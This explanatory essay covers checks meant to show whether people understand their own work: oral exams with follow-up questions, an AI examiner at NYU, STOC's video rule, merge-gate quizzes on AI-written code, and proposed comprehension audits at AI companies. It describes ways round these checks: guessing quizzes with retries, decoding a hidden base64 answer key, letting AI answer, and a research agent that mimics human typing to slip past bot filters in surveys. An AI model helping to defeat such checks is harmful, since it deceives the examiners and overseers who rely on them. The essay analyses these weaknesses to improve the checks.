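Pearson also has people check the content of answers to seven of the 22 question types, according to its *PTE changes 2025*. If the human and the AI disagree, a second human decides. Pearson said that one purpose was to better detect copied or unoriginal responses. According to the blog TOEFL Resources, people had checked only answers that the software flagged as anomalous before Pearson brought in human raters for Describe Image and a similar task. The blogger counted at least 37 uses of "templated responses"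 in a Pearson webinar about that change.

### Detecting memorized speech

Human raters report hearing rehearsed answers. In the OPIc, a computer-based speaking test, raters can tick a box to indicate rehearsed material. In Cox's study of a sample of 300 Korean exams, 20 percent of the raters' comments mentioned rehearsed material. This suggests that rehearsal is common, but the figure isn't a detection rate, because we can't tell from the comments which candidates had really rehearsed.

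Measuring accuracy requires recordings of people whose preparation is known. *How Scripted is this Going to Be?* (Burton, 2020) used eight recordings, four of test takers who had seen the question a week earlier and four of test takers who had not. Fifty-eight raters scored them on five indicators of authentic speech and four of proficiency. With only four prepared speakers, one person's stiff manner could be the sole reason many raters called that recording scripted. A study with so few speakers can explore what sounds scripted to raters, but it can't establish how often they would be wrong about candidates in general.

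The error rate matters because the penalty is severe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates recite a template, and raters catch 80 of them but also wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 900. Then 45 of the 125 people flagged, or 36 percent, would have spoken spontaneously. A second rater could correct some of these mistakes, but perhaps not if both raters mistake nervous, formal speech for recitation.

Software can compare far more answers than a person can remember. ETS, which runs the TOEFL, has developed an Automated Speech Similarity Detector to find candidates who read out prepared or copied answers. Fauss et al. (2026) explain that candidates may use answers to leaked or reused questions, or generic templates that they barely have to modify. Candidates who take the test at home are harder to supervise, since there is often only one camera, which doesn't show the whole room. Such a detector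 probably works best on popular templates, because an answer written privately and used once would resemble nothing else in the collection.

### Why follow-up questions expose rehearsal

Raters and software judge an answer after the candidate has finished. An examiner who is present can instead ask a *follow-up question*, made up on the spot and based on the answer.

Suppose an examiner asks the engineer who is reviewing the pump plan why the operators wait a full day after each stage. The engineer has rehearsed the answer and replies that they need to watch the new software through a morning rush and a quiet night. The examiner then asks what they should do if a stage ends on a Friday evening. Saturday may not have a normal morning rush, so the operators should probably wait until after Monday morning. An engineer who understands the reason for the wait can work this out in a few seconds,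 but one who has only memorized the reason may well say that a full day is enough, because that is what the plan specifies.

If the engineer suggests waiting until Monday, the examiner can ask which pressure readings on Monday would justify going back to the old software. Someone preparing a script would need an answer to this question and to whatever the examiner would have asked after a different reply. If each answer could lead to five follow-ups, there would be 25 possible sequences of two follow-ups and 125 of three.

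Several follow-ups are also much better evidence than one. Suppose people who understand the plan can answer 95 percent of follow-ups convincingly, and people who have only rehearsed can do so for 40 percent. One convincing reply multiplies the odds that someone understands by about 2.4. If the examiner asks three follow-ups and requires a convincing reply to each, 86 percent of those who understand would pass, compared with 6 percent of those who don't, so a pass multiplies the odds by about 13. This calculation treats the replies as independent, but a person who bluffs well once will probably bluff well again, so the real advantage is smaller.

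Follow-up questions are much less useful if everyone gets the same ones. "Can you give an example?" and "What are the main risks?" suit almost any plan, so a person can prepare for them as easily as for the first question. An examiner can write follow-ups in advance, as long as the person answering can't predict which ones will come up.

### An AI examiner at New York University

Oral exams take a lot of staff time, a major reason universities rarely use them. Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at NYU's business school, and Konstantinos Rizakos tried to reduce that time by having an AI conduct and grade the exams. They describe the results in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026). In a course on managing AI products, Ipeirotis had noticed that students handed in thoughtful written analyses, but many could not explain a single decision from their own work when questioned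 in class.

The AI examiner became the final exam for two groups of students. They took it at home, at any time within nine days, and had to record themselves on a webcam. An AI voice first asked about the student's own project, including the choice of data, how the student had evaluated the product, and how it might fail. It then discussed one of the business cases from the course. Three language models from different companies graded the transcript on five criteria, read one another's scores and reasons, and revised their own scores. One of them then produced the final grade. The main results were as follows:

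| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Grading cost per exam | $0.29 | $0.96 |
| Scores on which all three models agreed, before discussion | 29% | 49% |
| The same, after discussion | 74% | 86% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, before discussion | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, after discussion | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
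| Students who agreed that it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |

The grading costs don't include the voice service, which cost the researchers $99 a month. At a larger scale, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40 in total, compared with $25 for two human graders paid $25 an hour. Writing the questions and grading criteria for a new exam also took four to eight hours.

*Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement between graders beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 if they agree perfectly, and researchers usually regard 0.8 as good. The models reached this level only after they had seen one another's scores. Some of the improvement may come from one model pointing out evidence that another had missed, and some from models moving toward the others' scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think it was mostly the former but can't rule out the latter. The lower figures, from before the models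 saw one another's scores, are the better guide to how much a student's score would depend on which model graded the exam.

Agreement also doesn't prove that the grades were right. The instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 exams from the first group themselves. The instructor's grades were close to those of the most lenient model, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter models' lower scores after reading the evidence they had quoted. The comparison was informal, and reading a list of a student's mistakes is likely to make any grader stricter. A better test would have experts grade the transcripts without seeing the models' scores.

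### Predictable cases and rehearsed projects

The researchers told the AI examiner to pick one of eight business cases at random. In the first few days, it picked the case about the property company Zillow in six of seven exams. After they removed that case, it picked one about predictive policing in 14 of the 22 exams over the next two days. A student who had asked a few classmates would have had a good idea of which case to prepare. For the second group, ordinary code picked the case, and no case came up in more than 22 percent of exams.

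Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a scripted answer breaks down within one or two follow-up questions. The failures they saw in class support this, but their trial didn't measure it, because it had no group of students known to have rehearsed without understanding. They could create one by giving volunteers another student's project and an hour to prepare, and having the AI examine them as if the project were their own. The share who passed would be an estimate of how often rehearsal alone is enough to pass.

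They also argue that a student who rehearses until no follow-up causes trouble has learned the material, which is true if the questions could cover any part of it. But a student who knows that the examiner always asks about data, evaluation and possible failures could rehearse those subjects thoroughly and still not know why anyone would want the product.

### Fairness, bias and anxiety

Examiners differ in strictness, and so did the models. Before discussion, average scores in the first group ranged from 13.0 out of 20 for the strictest model to 16.3 for the most lenient. Research that Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite found that human examiners are more consistent when they share criteria set in advance. Teachers can also easily give their own students credit for what they believe the students know. An examiner from another department avoids this but may find it harder to think of good follow-up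 questions.

Follow-ups also make it harder to treat everyone equally, because each person takes a slightly different exam. Some of the NYU students complained about this. Only 33 percent of those surveyed in the first group considered the AI a fair evaluator, compared with 56 percent in the second. Airline regulators face a similar trade-off with their standard emergencies. An examiner can limit the unfairness by asking everyone the same opening questions and grading the follow-ups by the same criteria.

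Students can also get unequal help during the exam. According to Fortune, the NYU examiner gives clues to students who get stuck. A clue may help a nervous student, but it may also reveal the answer, so the grade should reflect how much help the student needed.

Some of the stress was avoidable. With the first group, the AI examiner used a clone of a professor's voice that students described as aggressive and condescending, and it interrupted students who paused to think, asking whether they were still there. Of its turns that contained a question, 31 percent contained two or more. The researchers replaced the voice and cut that share to 11 percent, and fewer students in the second group found the exam more stressful than a written one. All nine survey respondents who had taken an oral exam before found this one more stressful than a written exam, so unfamiliarity with oral exams is probably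 not the main cause. A few students who normally receive accommodations for anxiety found the AI less stressful than their usual exams.

Speaking also puts some people at a disadvantage, and they may fail despite understanding the material. One international student reported knowing the answers but struggling to express them in English under pressure, and people who stutter or think more slowly face a similar difficulty. Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend adjustable time limits, a practice run, and a written alternative for people who can't use the voice format. In PTE Academic, human raters judge only what a candidate says, without seeing a name or photograph, while software scores pronunciation and fluency. An examiner who talks to someone live can't avoid hearing an accent, but a second examiner could grade the content from a transcript.

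### The video rule at STOC 2027

Theoretical computer science faces a newer version of the problem. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI can now help people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee worries about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their papers. It therefore requires a video with every submission to the 2027 conference, mainly to make sure that the authors understand their result and can present it.

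Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last about 20 to 30 minutes, and at least one author must present it and be visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, organize the talk and edit the recording, but not to present the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. STOC's *Call for Papers* nevertheless states that the written paper remains the primary object of review.

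This rule makes it harder to submit papers in bulk, since someone has to record a long technical talk for each one. It is much weaker as a check on understanding. The committee tells authors in advance which points to cover, such as the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. An author could ask an AI for a script of about 3,500 words for a 25-minute talk, read it from a screen, and re-record any sentence that came out badly.

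The computer scientist Lance Fortnow is more optimistic in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026). He thinks the video will check that at least one author understands the paper, and that reviewers could easily tell if an AI had written the script. Reviewers may catch careless authors this way, but a polished script doesn't prove that its reader lacks understanding, since many careful speakers write out their talks and some now use AI to improve their English. Fortnow also worries that judging papers by their videos would hurt authors who aren't native English speakers.

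A live conversation would be a better check. A reviewer could ask what happens to a theorem without one of its assumptions, or where the proof would fail for a slightly stronger result. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that theory faculty have recommended something similar for hiring. They want departments to consider at most three of a candidate's papers written since July 2026, and to test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly. They suggest more mathematical interviews or a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a board and listeners can interrupt.

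The obvious objection is that the calls would take too much time. STOC 2027 received 1,665 submissions. If the committee's 99 members split 15-minute calls about all of them equally, each would spend a little over four hours on calls, or more than eight if two members joined every call. Scheduling and preparation would add a lot more, and not every member could question every author competently. The committee could instead call authors only about papers it was about to accept and a random sample of the others. Authors would still have to be ready for questions, even though most would never get a call.

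### Speech or unforeseen questions

Rehearsed answers are easiest to expose when the person answering can't foresee the question, as in the NYU exam or a chalk talk, but not in a recorded video. Speaking alone doesn't expose rehearsal, because a person can deliver a PTE template or an AI-written talk without understanding it. Unfamiliar questions can also expose memorized answers in writing, as they did in the NASA experiment with student pilots, which was entirely on paper.

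Examiners can ask unforeseen questions more easily in a live spoken examination, because they can respond to a vague phrase within seconds, before the person has time to look anything up. A supervised typed conversation could achieve much the same and would be fairer to people who speak slowly or with difficulty, though it would take longer.

Neither format prevents assisted answering. An AI listening through an earpiece hears the follow-up question when the examinee does and can suggest a reply. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that if a fluent student repeated such replies naturally, neither the transcript nor the video would reveal the help. Remote versions of the audit meetings that some people have proposed for AI researchers would have the same weakness. If the water utility wants to know what its engineer understands without help, the examiner should ask the questions in person, in a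 room without phones, earpieces or camera glasses.

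## Quizzes that programmers must pass before merging AI-written code

Some programmers already take comprehension checks on AI-written work, but they do so at their own desks, often with an AI assistant open in another window. The checks cover *pull requests*, which are proposals to change a program's code. A pull request lists every line it would add or remove (the *diff*), and colleagues can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it. *Merging* it adds the change to the code the whole team shares.

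At the water utility, an AI might write a pull request with 150 lines of code that restart the pumps one by one after a power cut. If an engineer approves it without reading the code, a mistake may go unnoticed until the next power cut. Programmers call this habit "LGTM", short for "looks good to me", a comment that often accompanies such approvals.

### Three tools

Three small tools try to make someone read the code before it is merged. All three run automatically on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, and use a language model to write questions about the proposed changes.

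A programmer known as dkamm announced PR Quiz, the earliest of these tools, in July 2025. According to dkamm's documentation, also titled *PR Quiz*, the tool starts when a reviewer approves a pull request that changes at least 100 lines. An OpenAI model, by default o4-mini, writes a multiple-choice quiz, and the tool shows it on a temporary web page. The reviewer has ten minutes and three attempts, and nobody can merge the change until the reviewer passes. Teams can change these settings and can allow unlimited attempts. Since every approval starts the tool, a reviewer who runs out of attempts could probably approve again and get a new quiz.

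Commit Comprehension Gate (2026) quizzes the author of a pull request, who is in effect its first reviewer if an AI wrote all of it. The tool's maker, IslandBytes, describes the design in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*. Anthropic's model Claude writes three multiple-choice questions, which the tool posts as a comment on the pull request. The author replies in the same thread, and the tool compares the replies with a stored answer key and blocks the merge until all three are right. Authors can retry without limit, and the questions stay the same unless the code changes.

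*PR Guard* (Mohammad, 2025) also tests the pull request's author, but with written answers. A language model writes three questions, reads the author's answers and decides whether the author understands the change. If it decides the author does not, it posts its reasons and the check does not pass. Mohammad mentions no limit on attempts.

### Guessing with retries

Someone who guesses at random on three questions with four options each has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right on the first attempt. But if the tool marks each answer and allows retries on the same questions, the guesser can keep the right answers, try a new option for each of the others, and pass in at most four attempts.

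Of the three tools, only Commit Comprehension Gate combines multiple-choice questions with unlimited retries by default. IslandBytes doesn't specify how many options each question has, or whether authors learn which of their answers were wrong. If they learn only that they failed, a guesser could need up to 64 attempts, which colleagues would see in the comment thread. Authors could pass PR Quiz by eliminating wrong options only if their team removed the retry limit and the quiz marked each answer. They couldn't do this with PR Guard, which requires written answers, although they may learn what to write next from its reasons for rejecting an answer.

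Limiting the number of attempts may not help much. A fourth tool, which sphinx-ci's *Documentation* describes, by default asks ten questions, requires 70 percent and allows three attempts. The chances of passing by blind guessing, with four options per question and the same questions each time, are as follows:

| | 3 questions, all must be right | 10 questions, 7 must be right |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.6% | 0.4% |
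| Three attempts, learning only "pass" or "fail" | 4.7% | About 1% |
| Three attempts, each answer marked | 42% | 78% |
| Unlimited attempts, each answer marked | 100% | 100% |

The longer quiz is harder than the shorter one to pass by guessing on a single attempt, but much easier if the guesser gets three attempts and is told which answers were wrong after each. By the third attempt, a guesser has found the right option for three quarters of the questions on average, which is above the pass mark. Real authors would do better than a guesser on either quiz, because they know something about the code and the model-written options may contain cues.

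People who understand the code and answer 95 percent of questions correctly would pass the three-question quiz on the first attempt 55 times as often as people who guess blindly. If people can retake the quiz without limit and each attempt is marked, everyone eventually passes, so a team that wants evidence of understanding would have to look at the first attempt.

Asking new questions after every failed attempt would also solve the problem. Someone guessing blindly would then have about a 4.6 percent chance of passing within three attempts, whether or not the tool marked each answer. IslandBytes generates questions once per version of the code to keep costs predictable, but it estimates the typical cost at only 5 to 10 cents per pull request.

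Programmers may not need to guess the quiz answers. Commit Comprehension Gate hides its answer key in the same comment as the questions to avoid needing a database. The key is invisible on the page, but it is written in base64, a standard way of representing data as plain characters, which any programmer can decode in seconds. The sample in IslandBytes's post begins with characters that decode to `{"questions": [`. Encrypting the key with a password stored in the project's settings would prevent this without a database.

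### Having an AI answer the quiz

dkamm announced PR Quiz in *Show HN*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One of the first people to reply joked that the next week's announcement would be a tool that "uses AI to answer PR quizzes". dkamm replied "Cluely 2.0", a reference to a startup known for selling covert AI help in job interviews. Three other commenters also thought of using AI to answer the quizzes. One of them, replying to somebody who wanted to discipline or fire programmers who often failed, predicted that those programmers would soon have an AI answer for them. Another commenter suggested submitting a pull request that deletes the quiz.

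Some commenters doubted that the AI would know the right answers. If its answer key is wrong, a programmer who has read the code carefully may fail, while one who asks a similar model may get the same wrong answer and pass. Memorizing the FAA's outdated answer about radioactive leaks gave pilots the same advantage.

Mohammad concedes that programmers can have a language model answer PR Guard's questions, but says the tool depends heavily on a team's culture. IslandBytes is more confident and writes that bots can't satisfy its gate. But the gate only checks which account posted the answers, so it can't detect whether a programmer copied them from a chatbot.

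Online surveys show how easily AI passes checks meant for people. Survey researchers use *attention checks*, questions with a known right answer, to filter out bots and people who click without reading. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that took surveys under invented identities and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. It faced 20 attention checks, 300 times each, and failed only 10 of the 6,000 trials. Nine of the 20 checks tested reading comprehension. Another question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

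Westwood's agent used o4-mini, the model that writes PR Quiz's questions by default. The agent's result on attention checks is weak evidence about difficult questions on code, because anyone who reads an attention check should pass it. But a model answering a quiz about a pull request can read the whole diff, and the model that wrote the questions had little or no more information. The answering model would probably do well on most of the questions.

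Researchers can often detect such agents by how they answer. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on various AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person. The most effective test looked for inhuman typing, such as a very even rhythm. Together, the best five tests flagged every run by agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey, along with 2.4 percent of the people. One agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practice on them, was never caught.

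That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while people took 8.2 minutes and earned $1, so nobody could make money with it. This wouldn't deter a programmer, who wants to save time and doesn't need such an elaborate agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use AI only to improve their own answers. A programmer who reads an AI's answer in one window and selects it in the quiz window would be at least as hard to detect.

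Some AI agents refuse to take surveys. In trials for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Google's Gemini agent declined all 90 times because the consent form required answers from a human, and Perplexity's agent completed only 7 of 30 surveys. The quiz tools could also state that a human must answer, but a programmer could leave that out when pasting the questions into a chatbot, and the request would then look like an ordinary question about code.

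### Effects on people who answer honestly

The makers of these tools mainly want programmers to understand the code they merge. dkamm offers PR Quiz as a way for reviewers to test their own understanding, and Mohammad wants PR Guard to push authors to understand what they contribute. A quiz could help them do that even if cheating is easy, though a pass might then prove little to anyone else. An engineer who means to answer honestly may read the diff more carefully because questions are coming, or learn from a wrong answer that they need to read it again.

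In the survey for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25 percent of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and all but one had at some point accepted AI code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported accepting such code less often (a correlation of −0.53). Both answers are self-reports, and careful readers may differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that making people read the code would prevent bugs.

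Working code also doesn't prove that its author understands it. One participant in *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) used an AI assistant to write code that passed all 13 tests, but scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension. Reviewers seem aware of this risk. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, 61 percent of whom required more evidence before approving AI-written pull requests than human-written ones. A passed quiz should do little to reassure reviewers if an AI could have answered it.

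*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing these tools. In it, 78 novice programmers had up to 90 minutes to build a web app for enrolling in courses. One group worked without AI, another used Claude, and a third used Claude with an *explanation gate*, which blocked AI-written code until a second model accepted the participant's explanation of it. After a poor explanation, that model asked guiding questions and let the participant try again, so the gate is more like PR Guard than the multiple-choice tools. Sankaranarayanan then took AI away from everyone, put a bug into each app and gave participants 30 minutes to fix it.

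| | No AI | AI | AI with explanation gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the finished app | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average time spent building it | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Participants who fixed the bug | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate group was slower than the other AI group but much better at fixing the bug. The difference of 38 percentage points is unlikely to be luck, but the groups were small, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between about 14 and 63 points. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass the gate, and each retry required a better explanation, so retries don't always make a check useless.

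The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit, because the gate's standard question pointed toward the bug. The question was how the code handles state updates, which are changes to the data the app tracks. The bug made the app show a course as added before the server had confirmed it, so the course could vanish when the user refreshed the page. Of the gate-group participants who fixed it, 64 percent said they knew where to look only because of the gate. A bug in an unrelated part of the app would have been a fairer test of understanding.

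Sankaranarayanan also concedes that the interruption may have helped independently of the explaining, and that experienced programmers may benefit less. Participants knew they were being monitored, which probably discouraged them from having an AI write their explanations. Programmers at work would have more opportunity to do that and, with a deadline, more reason.

Some people try to understand the code without having to pass a quiz. The six participants who fixed the bug after unrestricted AI use had asked Claude for an average of 4.2 explanations while building the app, compared with 0.4 among those who failed. A student in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) described rewriting AI-generated code and making sure it was clear before using it. A compulsory quiz would add little for such people, so it would mainly help those who are willing to answer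 honestly but wouldn't otherwise read the code closely.

Reviewers may wait for the questions and then search the diff for the answers. PR Quiz's ten-minute limit, whose stated purpose is only to keep the tool from running indefinitely, leaves time for this. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) gave participants only two to three minutes to answer four multiple-choice questions without AI, so that they would read the code beforehand. They could still see the code during the quiz but had little time to study it. A similar limit would encourage reviewers to read the code before they approve it, but would also fail some who understand it but work slowly.

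Nobody appears to have measured whether PR Quiz, Commit Comprehension Gate or PR Guard reduces defects or improves understanding. Few people may be using them. PR Guard had one follower on Product Hunt's *PR Guard* page (2025), and Commit Comprehension Gate's launch there received no upvotes, according to hunted.space's *Commit Comprehension Gate*. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that such evaluations are also missing for two learning features from AI companies, ChatGPT's study mode and a Claude Code setting that asks programmers to write small parts of the code themselves.

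A large software team could run the missing experiment by requiring the quiz for a random half of its pull requests. It could then compare how many changes in each half later needed repairs, and ask a sample of the programmers to fix a new bug in the code they submitted, without using AI.

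## Proposed comprehension audits at AI companies

Programmers are alone when they take the quizzes described in the previous section, and they use a computer that can also run a chatbot. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a much more demanding check for companies that build the most advanced AI. Outside auditors would pick a piece of research that AI helped produce and question the people responsible for it. If those people couldn't explain it, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on that research.

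The proposal responds to these companies' growing use of AI in their own work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Anthropic also estimated that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also say nobody has shown that having other AI systems review the code is good enough to replace human understanding.

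### How an audit would work

Each audit covers one *contribution*, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs and that a person or team is responsible for. It could be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change in how the company trains a model. It may include many pull requests, or the work of hundreds of AI agents running at once. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

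The auditors begin by learning the company's systems, much as a new engineer would. They then follow its experiments, code changes and upcoming releases. They choose some contributions to audit at random, and others because the work is important or because people seem to have paid little attention to it.

The auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the code, the results and any records of decisions, and write an agenda of topics and possible follow-up questions. They may use AI to learn about the work, but must understand it well enough to run the meeting themselves. Unless they picked the contribution at random, they can drop the audit if they find that the risk is low or that the team clearly understands the work. If they drop it, they explain why in a short report.

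They notify the team only after that. The company proposes who will attend, and the auditors can insist on other people who played a material role. The meeting must take place before the team has time to fill the gaps in its understanding, though Bodkin and colleagues don't set a number of days. If the team misses the deadline, its contribution goes on hold as if it had failed, so stalling doesn't help.

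The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to analyze them or compose answers. If they learned an answer only after finishing the work, they must say so, because the auditors want to know what the contributors understood while doing it.

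Nobody has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one contributor must be able to answer adequately. The required depth varies:

| Required depth | Aspects of the work |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | The inner workings of the AI model, the root causes of its behavior |

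The last row makes the standard achievable. Researchers often can't explain why a large model behaves as it does, so the auditors would not expect a team to know more about this than the rest of the field does.

An audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and a single critical gap is enough for a failure. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors have verified that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit can lose its authority to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases. A team can appeal to a review board, which should rely mainly on the original meeting because a second one would give the team more time to prepare.

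### Evidence on human review

To find out whether people are paying less attention to code, Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the nine months to June 2026. The table leaves out accounts that submit very large numbers of pull requests. Its last two rows are calculated from their published totals.

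| | January to March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests reviewed by another person | 77.5% | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 changed lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Changed lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, which Bodkin and colleagues think suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. But comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, so more than half of the decline in comments per line comes from pull requests getting longer. Reviewers may be reading the extra lines less carefully, or many of those lines may need little reading, since the counts include files that software generates automatically. AI-written code may also contain fewer of the small slips that reviewers used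 to comment on.

The decline was similar in the 332 repositories that were active throughout, so new projects joining the sample don't explain it. The decline was also nearly as large where the researchers detected no AI use, but some of that code was probably AI-written too, since many AI tools leave no trace.

The table omits 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. Other people reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but 20 percent in June 2026. But in the repositories that were active throughout, they still reviewed 44 percent in June 2026. The researchers chose these accounts by volume alone, so some may not use AI.

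No one could tell from even a large drop in comments how many people understand their own work. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and would use such figures only to decide where to look more closely. They also studied public projects, but the companies they worry about most do most of their work in private.

### A gap that appears on a follow-up question

Two fictional cases illustrate the audits. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, generated them, and Bodkin and colleagues edited them. In Case A, a five-person team has built a program that tries many ways of giving a model extra training, scores each resulting version, and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70 percent of the code. Colleagues reviewed every pull request, but the auditors noticed that the team's output had tripled while comments per line had fallen.

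The team lead describes the program well. Its score combines accuracy, a test that earlier abilities still work, and a safety rating. The lead also has a sensible reason for combining them, since separate requirements had held up too many runs. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead answers that the program would exclude it.

The auditor asks to see where the program excludes unfinished runs. Another contributor looks through the code and finds that it instead fills in their missing results with the median of the completed runs. If the completed runs had safety ratings of 60, 70 and 90, a version that crashed before its safety test would get 70, even if it would have scored 20. The auditor asks whether an unfinished run has ever beaten the completed ones, and the lead doesn't know.

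The team's design passes but its implementation fails, so the contribution fails. The program may not send any more versions to other teams until its makers have corrected the scoring and checked whether an unfinished run ever got through.

The case shows how a follow-up question could expose a gap, but it isn't evidence that real audits would do so, because the bug, the question and the answers were all chosen for the case. The published grading criteria mention edge cases, so a team that expected an audit might have asked an AI beforehand what happens to unfinished runs. The team would then have passed the audit and found the bug.

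In Case B, an engineer reran a test after a strange result and reported only the second run. The engineer can list three plausible causes but doesn't know which one was responsible, and can't justify leaving out the first result. The team still passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the audit tests whether people understand what they did, not how well they did it. Judging teams this way gives staff less reason to hide mistakes, but understanding and rigor are hard to separate. An engineer who can't justify leaving out a result arguably doesn't fully understand the analysis, and another auditor might have failed the team.

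### Three defenses against "unrepresentative passing"

Bodkin and colleagues use the term "unrepresentative passing" for passing by cramming or by having AI help with the answers. Cramming can produce real understanding. If a team studies its code with an AI tutor for three days before the meeting and ends up knowing it well, the company is safer. But the auditors examine a few contributions to estimate how well people understand hundreds of others, which nobody crammed for.

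The audits' first defense is a rule that no one may be disciplined or marked down in a performance review for failing. This removes one pressure that KPMG's auditors faced, the fear of lower pay. But a failed audit can still stop a release the whole company is waiting for. Managers and executives receive the report, and colleagues will probably find out which team caused the delay. The company also benefits from a pass, so it has a reason to coach its staff, as schools coached students once test scores mattered.

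The second defense is to give contributors short notice and not show them the agenda. This makes it hard to prepare for particular questions, but the topics and grading criteria are public. To pass on implementation, for example, a team must be able to explain edge cases, failure modes, dependencies and tests, and how the finished code differs from what the team asked for. Publishing the topics and criteria is fair, just as it is fair to tell pilots which subjects an exam covers. But an AI could write a briefing on these points whenever a team finishes a contribution, and the team might learn it in an evening.

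The auditors would also look for records showing that the team understood the work at the time, but AI can write those records too. Logs of people's conversations with AI agents would be better evidence, because auditors could see whether anyone questioned the agents' choices. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using such logs to decide what to audit. But once staff know this, they can ask a few questions just for the log.

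Staff would also learn from their colleagues' audits. With 17 audits a quarter and four contributors at each, up to 68 people could tell others what the auditors asked. The specific questions would rarely help another team, but it would help to know the auditors' habits, such as always asking what happens when a run stops early. Bodkin and colleagues recommend rotating auditors, which should make these habits harder to learn.

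News of an audit could also leak before the official notice. The auditors would work in the company's own systems, which probably record the files they open, and anyone who could see those records could warn a team. KPMG got this kind of advance warning when it obtained the list of audits its regulator planned to inspect. An AI company would have to hide the auditors' activity from its research staff.

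The third defense is the ban on AI-generated answers during the meeting. Contributors may still use an assistant to find files, so a summary of the code could easily appear on the same screen. The auditors could prevent this by operating the computer themselves. They can refuse to count an answer if they see signs of forbidden help or think it is rehearsed, but nobody knows how often they would be right. The ban also doesn't stop contributors from memorizing answers that an AI wrote before the meeting.

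Letting auditors depart from their agenda probably protects against rehearsed answers better than any of these three rules, because contributors can't memorize a reply to a question that depends on what they just said.

### How many audits are enough

Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit because nobody responsible understands them well enough. If auditors pick *n* contributions at random and recognize every such case, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if *f* is 25 percent, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance.

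Some of these teams, however, would pass through rehearsal. As before, let *g* be the probability that those who don't understand pass anyway. The auditors then see failures at a rate of only *f*(1 − *g*). If half of the teams that should fail pass through rehearsal, the visible rate is 12.5 percent, and the auditors need 35 audits for the same 99 percent chance:

| Share of teams that should fail but pass | Visible failure rate | Chance that 17 audits find a failure | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
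|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 99% | 17 |
| Half | 12.5% | 90% | 35 |
| Four fifths | 5% | 58% | 90 |

Even a perfect record therefore leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If all 17 contributions passed, the company could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 16 percent of its contributions would visibly fail. If half of the real failures stay hidden, the true failure rate could be as high as 32 percent.

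Auditors can make up for this by choosing risky contributions. If they could find a group in which half of the contributions deserved to fail, and half of those passed because of rehearsal, the visible failure rate would return to 25 percent and 17 audits would again be enough. This works only as long as staff can't easily manipulate the warning signs that auditors use to choose.

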